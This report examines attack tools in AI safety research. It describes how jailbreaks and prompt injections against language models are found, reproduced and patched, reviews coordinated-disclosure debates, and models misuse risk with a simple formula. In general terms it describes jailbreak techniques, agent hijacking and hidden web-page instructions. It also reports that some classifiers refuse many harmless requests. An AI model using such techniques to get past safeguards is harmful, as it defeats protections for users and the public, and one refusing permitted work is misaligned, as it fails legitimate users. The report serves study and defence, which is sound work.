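# Attack Tools in AI Safety Research: Repairing Models, Finding Root Causes and the Risk of Misuse

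## How a safety failure is found, explained and repaired

Attack tools in AI safety research are software, trained models or published methods that make an AI model break its safety rules. Researchers build them to find specific weaknesses that developers can repair before criminals find them. A tool that works for a researcher usually works for anyone who obtains it. Security specialists call this dual use, and it is why people disagree about which tools researchers should build and how much they should publish.

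Before releasing its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, searched for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that unlock help with a wide range of forbidden requests. The search used more than 700,000 processor-hours, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on a large set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the strongest model, Sol, completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack still succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI used the result to strengthen its defences, and the success rate for that attack fell to zero.

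The jailbreak gave OpenAI the evidence it needed for the repair, but it was also a working method for getting a very capable model to help with cyberattacks. The danger was small because OpenAI kept both the model and the method private. An outsider who finds a similar jailbreak in a public model has a usable attack until the developer repairs the flaw.

### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Developers protect a model in layers. Safety training changes the model itself, using examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as one to write ransomware. A classifier is a separate AI system that blocks requests or answers it flags as harmful. It might cut off an answer partway through if the model has started giving instructions for producing a toxin. OpenAI says that in its larger GPT-5.6 models, some classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests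 a harmful answer, the system pauses the text while a second check determines whether the user sees the rest.

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to get past these layers, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the user is more often the victim. For example, instructions hidden in a web page might make an assistant send its user's private data to a stranger. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attack research, treats both as methods of red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent, or for its benefit, to find weaknesses. Four private firms red-teamed GPT-5.6 for more than a month at OpenAI's invitation.

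### Five steps from failure to repair

OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. Someone has to find the failure first, and its cause has to be understood before anyone chooses a remedy. The full process therefore has five steps: find, reproduce, diagnose, repair and retest.

Some failures turn up without any attack. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who permit such use, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its rules. From this, it predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. User complaints and account monitoring reveal other failures. But these methods rely on what people have already asked, and a determined attacker tries things that hardly anyone has asked before. An attack tool can search for such requests in advance, though it will not find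 them all. Goldman (2025) reports in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* that Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the Def Con hacker conference, objects that a small team at any company or agency will always miss some use of a model.

A single harmful answer is weak evidence, because a model may respond differently to the same request on the next try. To reproduce a failure properly, researchers run the attack many times and calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The rate depends on what counts as success. Lin and colleagues note that some studies only check the answer for stock refusal phrases, while others have a language model judge whether the attack worked. A developer that keeps logs can rerun the original conversation without an attack tool. This shows whether that request still gets a harmful answer, but very little about how the model handles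 similar requests.

A working attack can also show whether a flaw matters. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

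Diagnosis means working out which part of the system let the attack through, which is much easier with privileged access. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off individual protections so that testers could probe the others separately. The institute's work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes to the product, some to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers.

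One group of these flaws lay in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. An engineer might have found such a flaw by reading the configuration. A classifier's errors on unusual phrasing can't be found as easily by reading, so testers generally have to test it with difficult examples to learn where it errs. Even then, they have found only the faulty layer and not the root cause, which is the property of a model's training or design that makes a whole class of failures possible.

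Once a developer knows where the fault is, it can use the attack to help make the repair. OpenAI improved its monitors by measuring them against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found. In adversarial training, a developer trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. A company can also make repairs that don't require an attack, such as limiting who may use the riskiest functions, closing accounts that show a pattern of misuse, or setting its classifiers to block more.

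Stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests. Anthropic said in 2026 that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model stop many harmless cybersecurity requests along with the dangerous ones. The company calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. OpenAI likewise acknowledged friction for ordinary users of Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its predecessors. A good attack tool can show developers where a safeguard fails, so they can strengthen it there and block fewer harmless requests.

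Attack tools are hardest to replace in retesting. Running an attack again shows directly whether a repair worked, whereas an attack may disappear from a company's traffic only because the attackers have changed their method. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of the company's next flagship model, Astra, to confirm that every jailbreak from earlier testing remained covered, along with a new round of red teaming. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

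The retest can go wrong for ordinary reasons. UK AISI took six hours to build a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version held up.

A test that finds no failures covers only the attacks that the testers ran. In every round of testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute still expects further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Its testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the live verdicts of the classifiers, so the same search would probably take an ordinary attacker longer. It is therefore also worth measuring how much effort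 a successful attack takes. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher named Davies described a rise of similar size, from ten minutes to seven hours, and said that testers had broken every system they tried.

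### Hosted and open-weight models

These repairs require the developer to control the system that people use. Developers control hosted models, which run on their own servers and which users reach over the internet, so a corrected classifier protects every user as soon as the developer installs it.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can publish a safer version, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The owner of a copy may decline the update, run the model without any classifier, or retrain it until the safety training no longer has much effect. Downloading the files also gives an attacker what Lin and colleagues call white-box access, the ability to examine a model's internal parameters. An attacker with only black-box access can just send requests and read the answers. Attacks developed on one model sometimes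 work on another, so an attacker can use an open-weight model to develop attacks on a hosted one.

A published attack on a hosted model loses its value once the developer blocks it, but one on an open-weight model can stay useful to attackers for as long as people keep the old files. This difference matters more as open-weight models improve. CAISI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, trailed the best closed models by about eight months in cybersecurity. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the reporting of security flaws, concluded that reporting schemes must now account for "uncontrolled fine-tunes", meaning copies that their holders have retrained.

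### The precedent in software security

Software researchers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can publish everything at once, which is called full disclosure. This warns users and pressures the maker to act, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw before a fix exists. Private disclosure, in which the finder tells only the maker, avoids that danger, but a maker under no pressure may leave the flaw in place for years without its customers knowing.

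Researchers and companies settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker first, waits for an agreed period while the maker prepares a repair, and then publishes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this as the outcome of a long tug-of-war between the two sides, with a customary waiting period of a few months. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded in 1988 at the Software Engineering Institute, made the arrangement easier to keep by acting as an intermediary. It takes in reports, arranges fixes among all the affected companies and publishes advisories afterwards, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. AI developers have so far adopted this system only in part.

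Experience with software has led security professionals to broadly favour finding and reporting flaws. As Anthropic summarises the reasoning, defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. The company concedes that attackers sometimes build their tools from public reports or by studying what a patch changed. Defenders still gain more because a patch usually exists by the time the report appears and users can install it. How far this argument applies to AI depends on whether developers can repair models in a similar way.

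### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing the query so that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what should come next, as the NCSC's David C explains in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore classes it as a residual risk, which organisations must manage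 through careful design and operation because no product will remove it.

A programmer can often trace a software bug to particular lines and rewrite them, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, observes that this makes a model's flaws harder to identify precisely, even when they are easy to exploit. The developer can retrain the model or add another filter, but either may change how the system handles requests unrelated to the attack.

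Repair is still possible. OpenAI reports that, on tests with known prompt injections hidden in search results and the output of other software, the score for resistance rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. Because the company already knew these attacks, the score doesn't show how well Sol would resist new ones. Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for both possibilities by permitting a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a patch will take a long time.

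People who accept these facts still disagree about attack research. Some think the repairs justify it. Others would restrict it because the tools also end up with people who want to cause harm. Still others think an attack is worth developing only if it reveals the cause of a failure, since patching a model against one attack may leave the next one just as easy to find.

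## The case that attack tools are justified by the repairs they allow

Researchers who build attack tools usually defend them by pointing to the repairs that follow. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. A weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it.
2. Attackers will find it independently, so silence protects people only for a while.
3. Developers repair what they can reproduce, and a working attack lets them reproduce the failure.
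4. A safeguard that nobody has seriously attacked gives false assurance.
5. Public evidence of a failure puts pressure on the developer to repair it.

If all five are true, a published attack gives criminals little they wouldn't have found anyway and leads to repairs that developers would otherwise have made late or never.

Academic researchers often make a shorter version of this case. Sumit Kumar Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, leads a team that breaks the safety measures of models from Meta and Microsoft. In the university's *Breaking AI on purpose* (2026), he says that showing exactly how defences break gives developers "the information they need to build defenses that actually hold up". He argues that hospitals and banks already depend on these systems, and that nobody can establish that they are safe just by trying prompts from the outside. *Jailbreak Transferability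 Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) acknowledges that such research also helps attackers, but describes understanding these failures as "a prerequisite for building robust safeguards".

Both statements explain why a repair might need an attack, without showing that an attack leads to a repair. The Florida announcement reports that the team's attack outperformed earlier methods on four standard tests but mentions no resulting fix by Meta or Microsoft.

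### Would attackers find the weakness anyway?

A weakness exists before anyone reports it, but it harms nobody until someone finds it. The case for attack tools therefore depends heavily on how soon an attacker would find it anyway. In ordinary software, researchers have estimated this by counting how often different people find the same flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put this rate at 12.7% across their data, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates ran from 1% to 9%. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes a press release from the research institute RAND that gives a rate of about 5.7% a year for flaws not yet known to the public. Those flaws remained undisclosed for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery.

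These figures count against the repair argument, because they suggest that most software flaws aren't found by someone else soon after they are first discovered. The figures may be too low, since criminals don't report the flaws they find. But the second finder isn't necessarily a criminal. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning researcher reported it. The case for reporting is therefore strongest when an attacker is likely to exploit the flaw first.

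AI has probably made independent discovery of the same flaws more common. In *Documentation*, a revision of the bug-reporting rules for the Linux operating system, Tarreau (2026) tells anyone who finds a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes a software maintainer who was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret. ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, disagreed in that discussion, replying that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

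Experiments on whether models can rediscover known flaws give mixed results. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave models the files containing flaws that AI systems had found before. Together the models found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Running a model four times instead of once found about 12 to 20 more flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six bugs linked to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 identified the right bug in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. A patient attacker with several models would find many of the same bugs as a researcher, but perhaps not those that only the strongest model can find easily.

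For jailbreaks, the evidence favours the repair argument more clearly. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the flagship models of four companies for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They combined common jailbreak techniques to look for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

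The expert's combinations worked far more often on the two weaker models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But random search was most successful in the same places, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of success rates, so an attacker without much skill could find the same weak points. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Those prices assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they partly measure how much the tool helps.

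The history of prompt injection also shows that a weakness may stay secret for only a few months. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Riley Goodside made it public that September, as Selvi (2022) recounts in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI therefore had four months' notice, but the problem still has no complete repair.

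### Reproducing failures and testing safeguards

The premise about reproduction has good support from software practice. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires every report to include a way to trigger the problem and confirm that it happened. Without one, developers can't tell whether a fix works. They also welcome working exploits, which they promise not to release without the reporter's consent unless already public.

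A working attack may be even more useful for AI than for other software. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, point out that a security team can often identify vulnerable software by its version number. But customers may adapt the same AI model in different ways, so a team may have to run the attack to learn whether its own copy is vulnerable. The team also has to repeat the attack because the results vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared ten answers to each prompt and found that nearly one prompt in five produced scores at both ends of the scale.

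The evidence for the danger of false assurance is even stronger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing them with fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated searches. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the prompt injection defences, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in an online contest with over 500 entrants also found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

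Even a broad public test can mislead if its attacks are weak. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the systems tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Timm and colleagues, however, used a jailbroken DeepSeek V4 Pro to generate the harmful answers from which they built their scoring guide, so the benchmark result alone doesn't show that the model is hard to jailbreak.

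### From publication to repair

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that publishing an attack leads to the flaw being repaired. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from published papers, public code and online forums. Defences that stop these techniques had also been described publicly, and several companies already used them. Even so, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert's designs produced 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

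Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving their layered defences, while the other two companies left known weaknesses open. Public knowledge of the attacks evidently wasn't enough to make every company act. FAR.AI hopes that ranking the companies publicly will push them to compete on security, but the ranking is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Companies can't wait for better models to solve the problem, because *State of Jailbreaks* reports that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in the compared models' resistance to jailbreaks. The improvements came from engineering work, which companies have to decide to fund.

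Some findings don't reach anyone who could act on them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw.

Some developers learn of a flaw but can't fix it without losing too much accuracy or spending too much money. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image-recognition systems from small alterations that make them misread a picture. The winning system's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

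A developer may also repair too little. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected, because companies tend to block the exact wording of a popular attack while the underlying technique still works in a new form. Their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so blocking one combination leaves many others available. In ordinary software, *X.js* (2026) found that almost half of the 2026 security advisories for the JavaScript packages it covered concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The earlier patch hadn't removed the wider problem, though the new flaw wasn't necessarily the old one returning.

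A repair to one model may not help the users of another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve models and found that only 4.7% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Protection may also weaken when a company updates its model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that the next minor release, Fable 5.1, lost most of the gain.

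*JailMeter* (2026) re-evaluated 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. This is what we would expect if attack tools lead to repairs, but the comparison can't separate the effect of publishing the attacks from that of other safety work.

### Carlini's spectrum

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic who co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, thinks attacking systems is important because nobody can fix a system without knowing that it's broken. He makes this argument in *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024), a reply to Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor who had accused him of not caring about security. Carlini also admits there that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it.

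Carlini places vulnerabilities on a spectrum according to how hard they are to fix. At one end are patchable vulnerabilities, which the people who built the system can fix, preventing any further exploitation. A flaw in a website is the usual example. Fixing it protects every visitor from it, so Carlini thinks the researcher should give the owner time to fix it before publishing.

At the other extreme, some vulnerabilities can't be patched. Suppose someone broke AES, a widely used method of encryption. Engineers could design a replacement, but neither that nor a private warning would protect encrypted files that attackers had already copied. People who hadn't been warned would also keep encrypting new files with AES. Carlini therefore sees less reason to wait the harder a vulnerability is to patch, and he favours publishing one like this at once, perhaps with a brief warning to the most prominent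 targets.

Carlini's attack on OpenAI's models is an example of the kind that can be patched. With ordinary customer access, he and his co-authors extracted part of two small models for less than $20, and estimated that extracting the same part of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The flaw was in how OpenAI had set up its service for developers, so Carlini told the company and waited for a fix before publishing. He still thought publication mattered, because the attack followed from simple facts about language models and linear algebra, and the next person to discover it might have exploited it in secret. Another researcher found the attack independently and published it a week after Carlini did.

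Artists use Glaze, a tool from Zhao's group, to make subtle changes to their pictures that are meant to spoil the training of any AI model that copies their work. Carlini and his colleagues found a way to remove this protection. A patch couldn't help artists who had already posted their pictures, since anyone could have saved copies and waited for an attack to appear. Carlini's team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but didn't wait for a patch. Carlini thought that with each day of delay, more artists might publish work in the belief that Glaze would protect it.

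He also weighs factors other than whether a flaw can be patched. If a flaw belongs to a wider class, he publishes even after the developer has fixed the particular case, so that others can avoid the same mistake. But he once kept a serious flaw from the public for four years. As a student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment and even withdraw them from the university. The flaw was patchable in principle, but the people who had built the system had left long before. Publishing wouldn't have protected the students, who had to use the system.

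The Berkeley case suggests a limit to the rule for unpatchable flaws. Publishing the attack on Glaze exposed the artists who had already relied on the tool, but it let others stop using it. But the victims of a jailbroken open-weight model are often people who never chose to use it. A hospital, for example, can't protect itself from an AI-assisted cyberattack by avoiding the model the attacker used. Publication might persuade a developer to protect its next model better, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Carlini allows for other considerations, including cases where publishing would lead to deaths but silence might lead to more.

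### Building, using and publishing

The repair argument often merges three claims: that researchers should build attack tools, use them on deployed systems, and publish them. The evidence is strongest for building them. Developers need working attacks to reproduce failures, and untested safeguards have repeatedly turned out to be weak. But only a small group needs the tools for these purposes. OpenAI, for example, used a jailbreak that it kept private to repair its GPT-5.6 safeguards.

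Deployed systems need separate testing because a laboratory copy of a model may lack the classifiers and settings that protect the public version, and results from last month's release may not apply to this month's. But a live test can do harm. Carlini, for example, could have demonstrated the Berkeley flaw by withdrawing real students from their courses. The need for a repair is a much stronger justification for tests that the owner has agreed to, or that affect only the tester's own account, than for tests on other people.

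The case for publishing assumes that attackers would soon find the weakness themselves and that publicity leads to repair. These two premises have the least consistent support. A researcher can also publish a finding without the tool behind it. Under the Linux kernel documentation, researchers who find a bug with AI should post the report publicly but share the means of triggering it only if a maintainer requests it. Timm and colleagues published their rankings but removed operational details. They gave the full report to the companies before publication and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers.

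Lohn and Hoffman argued in 2022 for including working attacks in more disclosures, so that users could test their own systems. They considered the risk modest because attacks on AI were unreliable and had caused little disruption outside the laboratory. The risk is harder to call modest for a jailbreak that leaves GPT-5.6 Sol almost as capable of cyberattacks as it was before. Users may still need a way to test their systems, but a bad public result can put pressure on a company even if not everyone has the attack that produced it.

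## The case that attack tools make misuse easier

Criminals can use a poor security ranking to choose which model to attack, but they still have to work out how to break it. An attack tool saves them that work. People who argue for restraint think attackers can use such a tool immediately and for as long as anyone keeps a copy, while repairs come late, cover only part of the problem or never arrive.

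### Skill, time and permanence

To find a good jailbreak by hand, a person has to understand how models respond and be willing to fail many times. Once a successful method is built into a program, people who couldn't have devised it can use it. Automation also saves time. *REPRO* (2026), for example, presents a system that evolves attack prompts automatically, so nobody has to write and test each one.

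Saving attackers time matters because safeguards have improved largely by making attacks take longer to develop. If testers spent hours developing an attack and then released a program that repeated it, anyone could skip those hours until the model's developer blocked the attack.

Researchers can't withdraw a tool once strangers have copied it. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* therefore treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It judged its materials by the worst harm they could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. It also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or physical ingredients, since publication adds little if they lack only the ingredients. It scrutinised indiscriminate weapons closely because their worst effects are catastrophic and making them takes specialised knowledge. For harms of this kind, a tool may be too dangerous to release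 even if it helps very few additional people.

A tool can also become more dangerous as models improve. Attackers may be able to run an automated search written for this year's models on next year's, and those models could help with more serious crimes.

Repairs offset these gains only if they reach the systems that attackers use, and a developer can't push them to downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Even companies that can repair their models may not be ready to do so. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 82% of AI vendors have no disclosure policy specific to AI. Many may think their ordinary policy is enough, but it may not suit a flaw that only retraining can fix.

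### Which side gains more from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out five factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The first two are whether each group would have had the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. An attacker or defender who already knows a technique, or can't follow the paper describing it, gains nothing from reading the paper.

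The attackers who benefit most are therefore those with enough skill to use the published knowledge but not enough to have discovered it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. A theoretical paper may help only a few specialists, but finished software helps many more people, including "script kiddies", a security term for people who run attacks they couldn't have written themselves.

The remaining factors concern the defence: how many people will look for a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. All three may favour the defender when the problem is a jailbreak of a hosted model. The developer of an open-weight model may find an equally good solution but be unable to deliver it.

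Researchers' publishing decisions don't always reflect this difference. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains one AI agent to jailbreak another, releases full attack transcripts only for open-weight models. It withholds successful attacks on commercial services to prevent immediate exploitation, so the published attacks target the models that developers are least able to repair. This choice is defensible because someone with an open-weight model can often remove its safety training directly, so a transcript may add little.

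The number of people looking for solutions also depends on what the research community rewards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The gap was wider in security venues, at 189 to 90, though some leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS, had more defence papers. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defence has to keep the model useful and hold up against attackers who adapt to it. University researchers can demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory, but fixing it may require changes to a commercial product.

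Zhang wants greater rewards for defence but doesn't ask for fewer attack papers. The counts probably understate defensive work, because companies often keep their protections secret. Zhang also notes that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions that exaggerate the threat. Some published tools may therefore help criminals less than their reported success rates suggest.

### Why the lessons of software may not apply

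Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. A patch usually protects the users of flawed software, but much misuse of AI exploits people and institutions. If a model writes convincing fraudulent emails, nobody can send the recipients a patch. Banks and employers have to change how they check identities, which is slow and expensive.

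They also drew on Peter Swire, a law professor who had compared computer security with physical security. Attackers can probe a firewall thousands of times and share what they learn, so hiding its design gives little protection. A concealed trap depends much more on secrecy, because an intruder may meet it only once. A chatbot is more like the firewall because anyone can send it many requests, which weakens the case for secrecy. But companies can close the accounts of people who keep probing, while someone with a ready-made attack may need only a few attempts.

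Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody should assume publication favours defence in AI just because it often does in software. They didn't conclude that AI research should be secret. They recommended learning from several neighbouring fields and then writing rules to suit AI.

Researchers still use the older argument against "security through obscurity" to defend publishing attacks. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), a study of attacks on customer-service agents, cites security guidance from 2002 for this purpose. That guidance gives developers a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it does little to justify giving attackers finished software. The study itself leaves out the details needed to carry out its attacks and offers them on request to trusted parties that the attacks may affect.

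Security specialists have also had to manage some flaws in older technology without a complete patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites Spectre, a flaw in the design of computer processors, and weaknesses in BGP, the system that directs traffic between networks on the internet. The paper still accepts that many AI flaws have no known fix and need more careful disclosure.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the framework to open-weight models. It tentatively agrees that releasing AI openly favours offence more than releasing software does, but notes that many factors affect the balance and defences may improve.

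In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) asked for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing technology allows. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the risks and defences that exist without the release, and looks for evidence of what the release would add. The assessor then considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and Bommasani found existing research insufficient to assess the marginal risk of misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

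Their demand is fair, but a lack of evidence about added risk doesn't show that a release is safe. Their review also dates from early 2024, and the models that a jailbreak can unlock have become much more capable since then.

*REPRO* makes a looser version of the same argument, defending its attack system partly on the grounds that manual red teaming and simpler automated methods are already widely available. But the system is useful to defenders only as far as it improves on those methods, and attackers would gain from the same improvement. *REPRO* also reports that nobody notified the commercial vendors before submission. It does describe its position on release as an ongoing judgement that could change.

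### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during a debate about whether a company should ever withhold an AI model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the decision, describes a staged release intended to give researchers time to reduce the risks and the public time to adapt.

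OpenAI released a larger version in May and offered still larger ones to selected partners working on countermeasures. The full model followed eight months after the first paper, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Some commentators applauded the caution, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Lawfare reported a suggestion that the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

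OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes that independent researchers find it harder to evaluate a model when they have only part of it. It also describes a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 within 24 hours to write scientific abstracts, and who might have done so months earlier if OpenAI had released the whole model at once.

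The paper introducing Grover, a fake-news generator from the same year, defended releasing it on the grounds that it was also the best detector of its own output. A good detector is useful, but it protects readers only if websites install it and forgers don't find a way around it.

GPT-2 is weak evidence for either side of this dispute, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. GPT-2 was also a general-purpose model, so OpenAI's caution delayed many harmless uses. An attack tool has far fewer uses outside security work, so the public loses less if its release is delayed.

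### When publication reduces misuse

A simple formula shows how misuse depends on repair. It is this report's own illustration and isn't based on measurements. Let p be the share of attackers who have a technique, and f the share of vulnerable systems that developers have repaired. If attackers choose their targets at random, misuse is proportional to p(1 − f), the chance that an attacker has the technique and targets a system on which it still works.

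Suppose 20% of attackers have the technique before publication, and developers have repaired 10% of systems. Misuse is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Publication raises the share of attackers with the technique to 80%. If it leads developers to repair 95% of systems, misuse falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If they repair only 15%, misuse rises to 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, nearly four times the original level.

Publication leaves misuse unchanged when 0.8(1 − f) = 0.18, which gives f = 0.775. Four times as many attackers now have the technique, so the share of unrepaired systems has to fall to a quarter of its earlier value, from 90% to 22.5%, to offset the increase.

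The repair rate at which publication breaks even is lower if attackers would soon have found the technique anyway. If half of them would have had it without publication, and the repair rate had stayed at 10%, misuse would have reached 0.45. Publication would then break even at a repair rate of about 44%.

A private report to developers makes publication harder to justify. If the report alone got 95% of systems repaired and only 20% of attackers had the technique, misuse would be 0.01. Publishing afterwards would raise it to 0.04. In this example, publication would result in less misuse than the private report only if the report left more than a fifth of systems unrepaired.

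The most serious omission is that attackers choose unrepaired systems. A criminal who wants help writing malware can try one model after another and needs only one that is vulnerable and capable enough. If 5% of systems remain unrepaired and every attacker can find one, misuse approaches 0.8 instead of 0.04. Assuming random targets is more realistic for prompt injection, where the attacker often has to deceive whichever assistant the victim uses.

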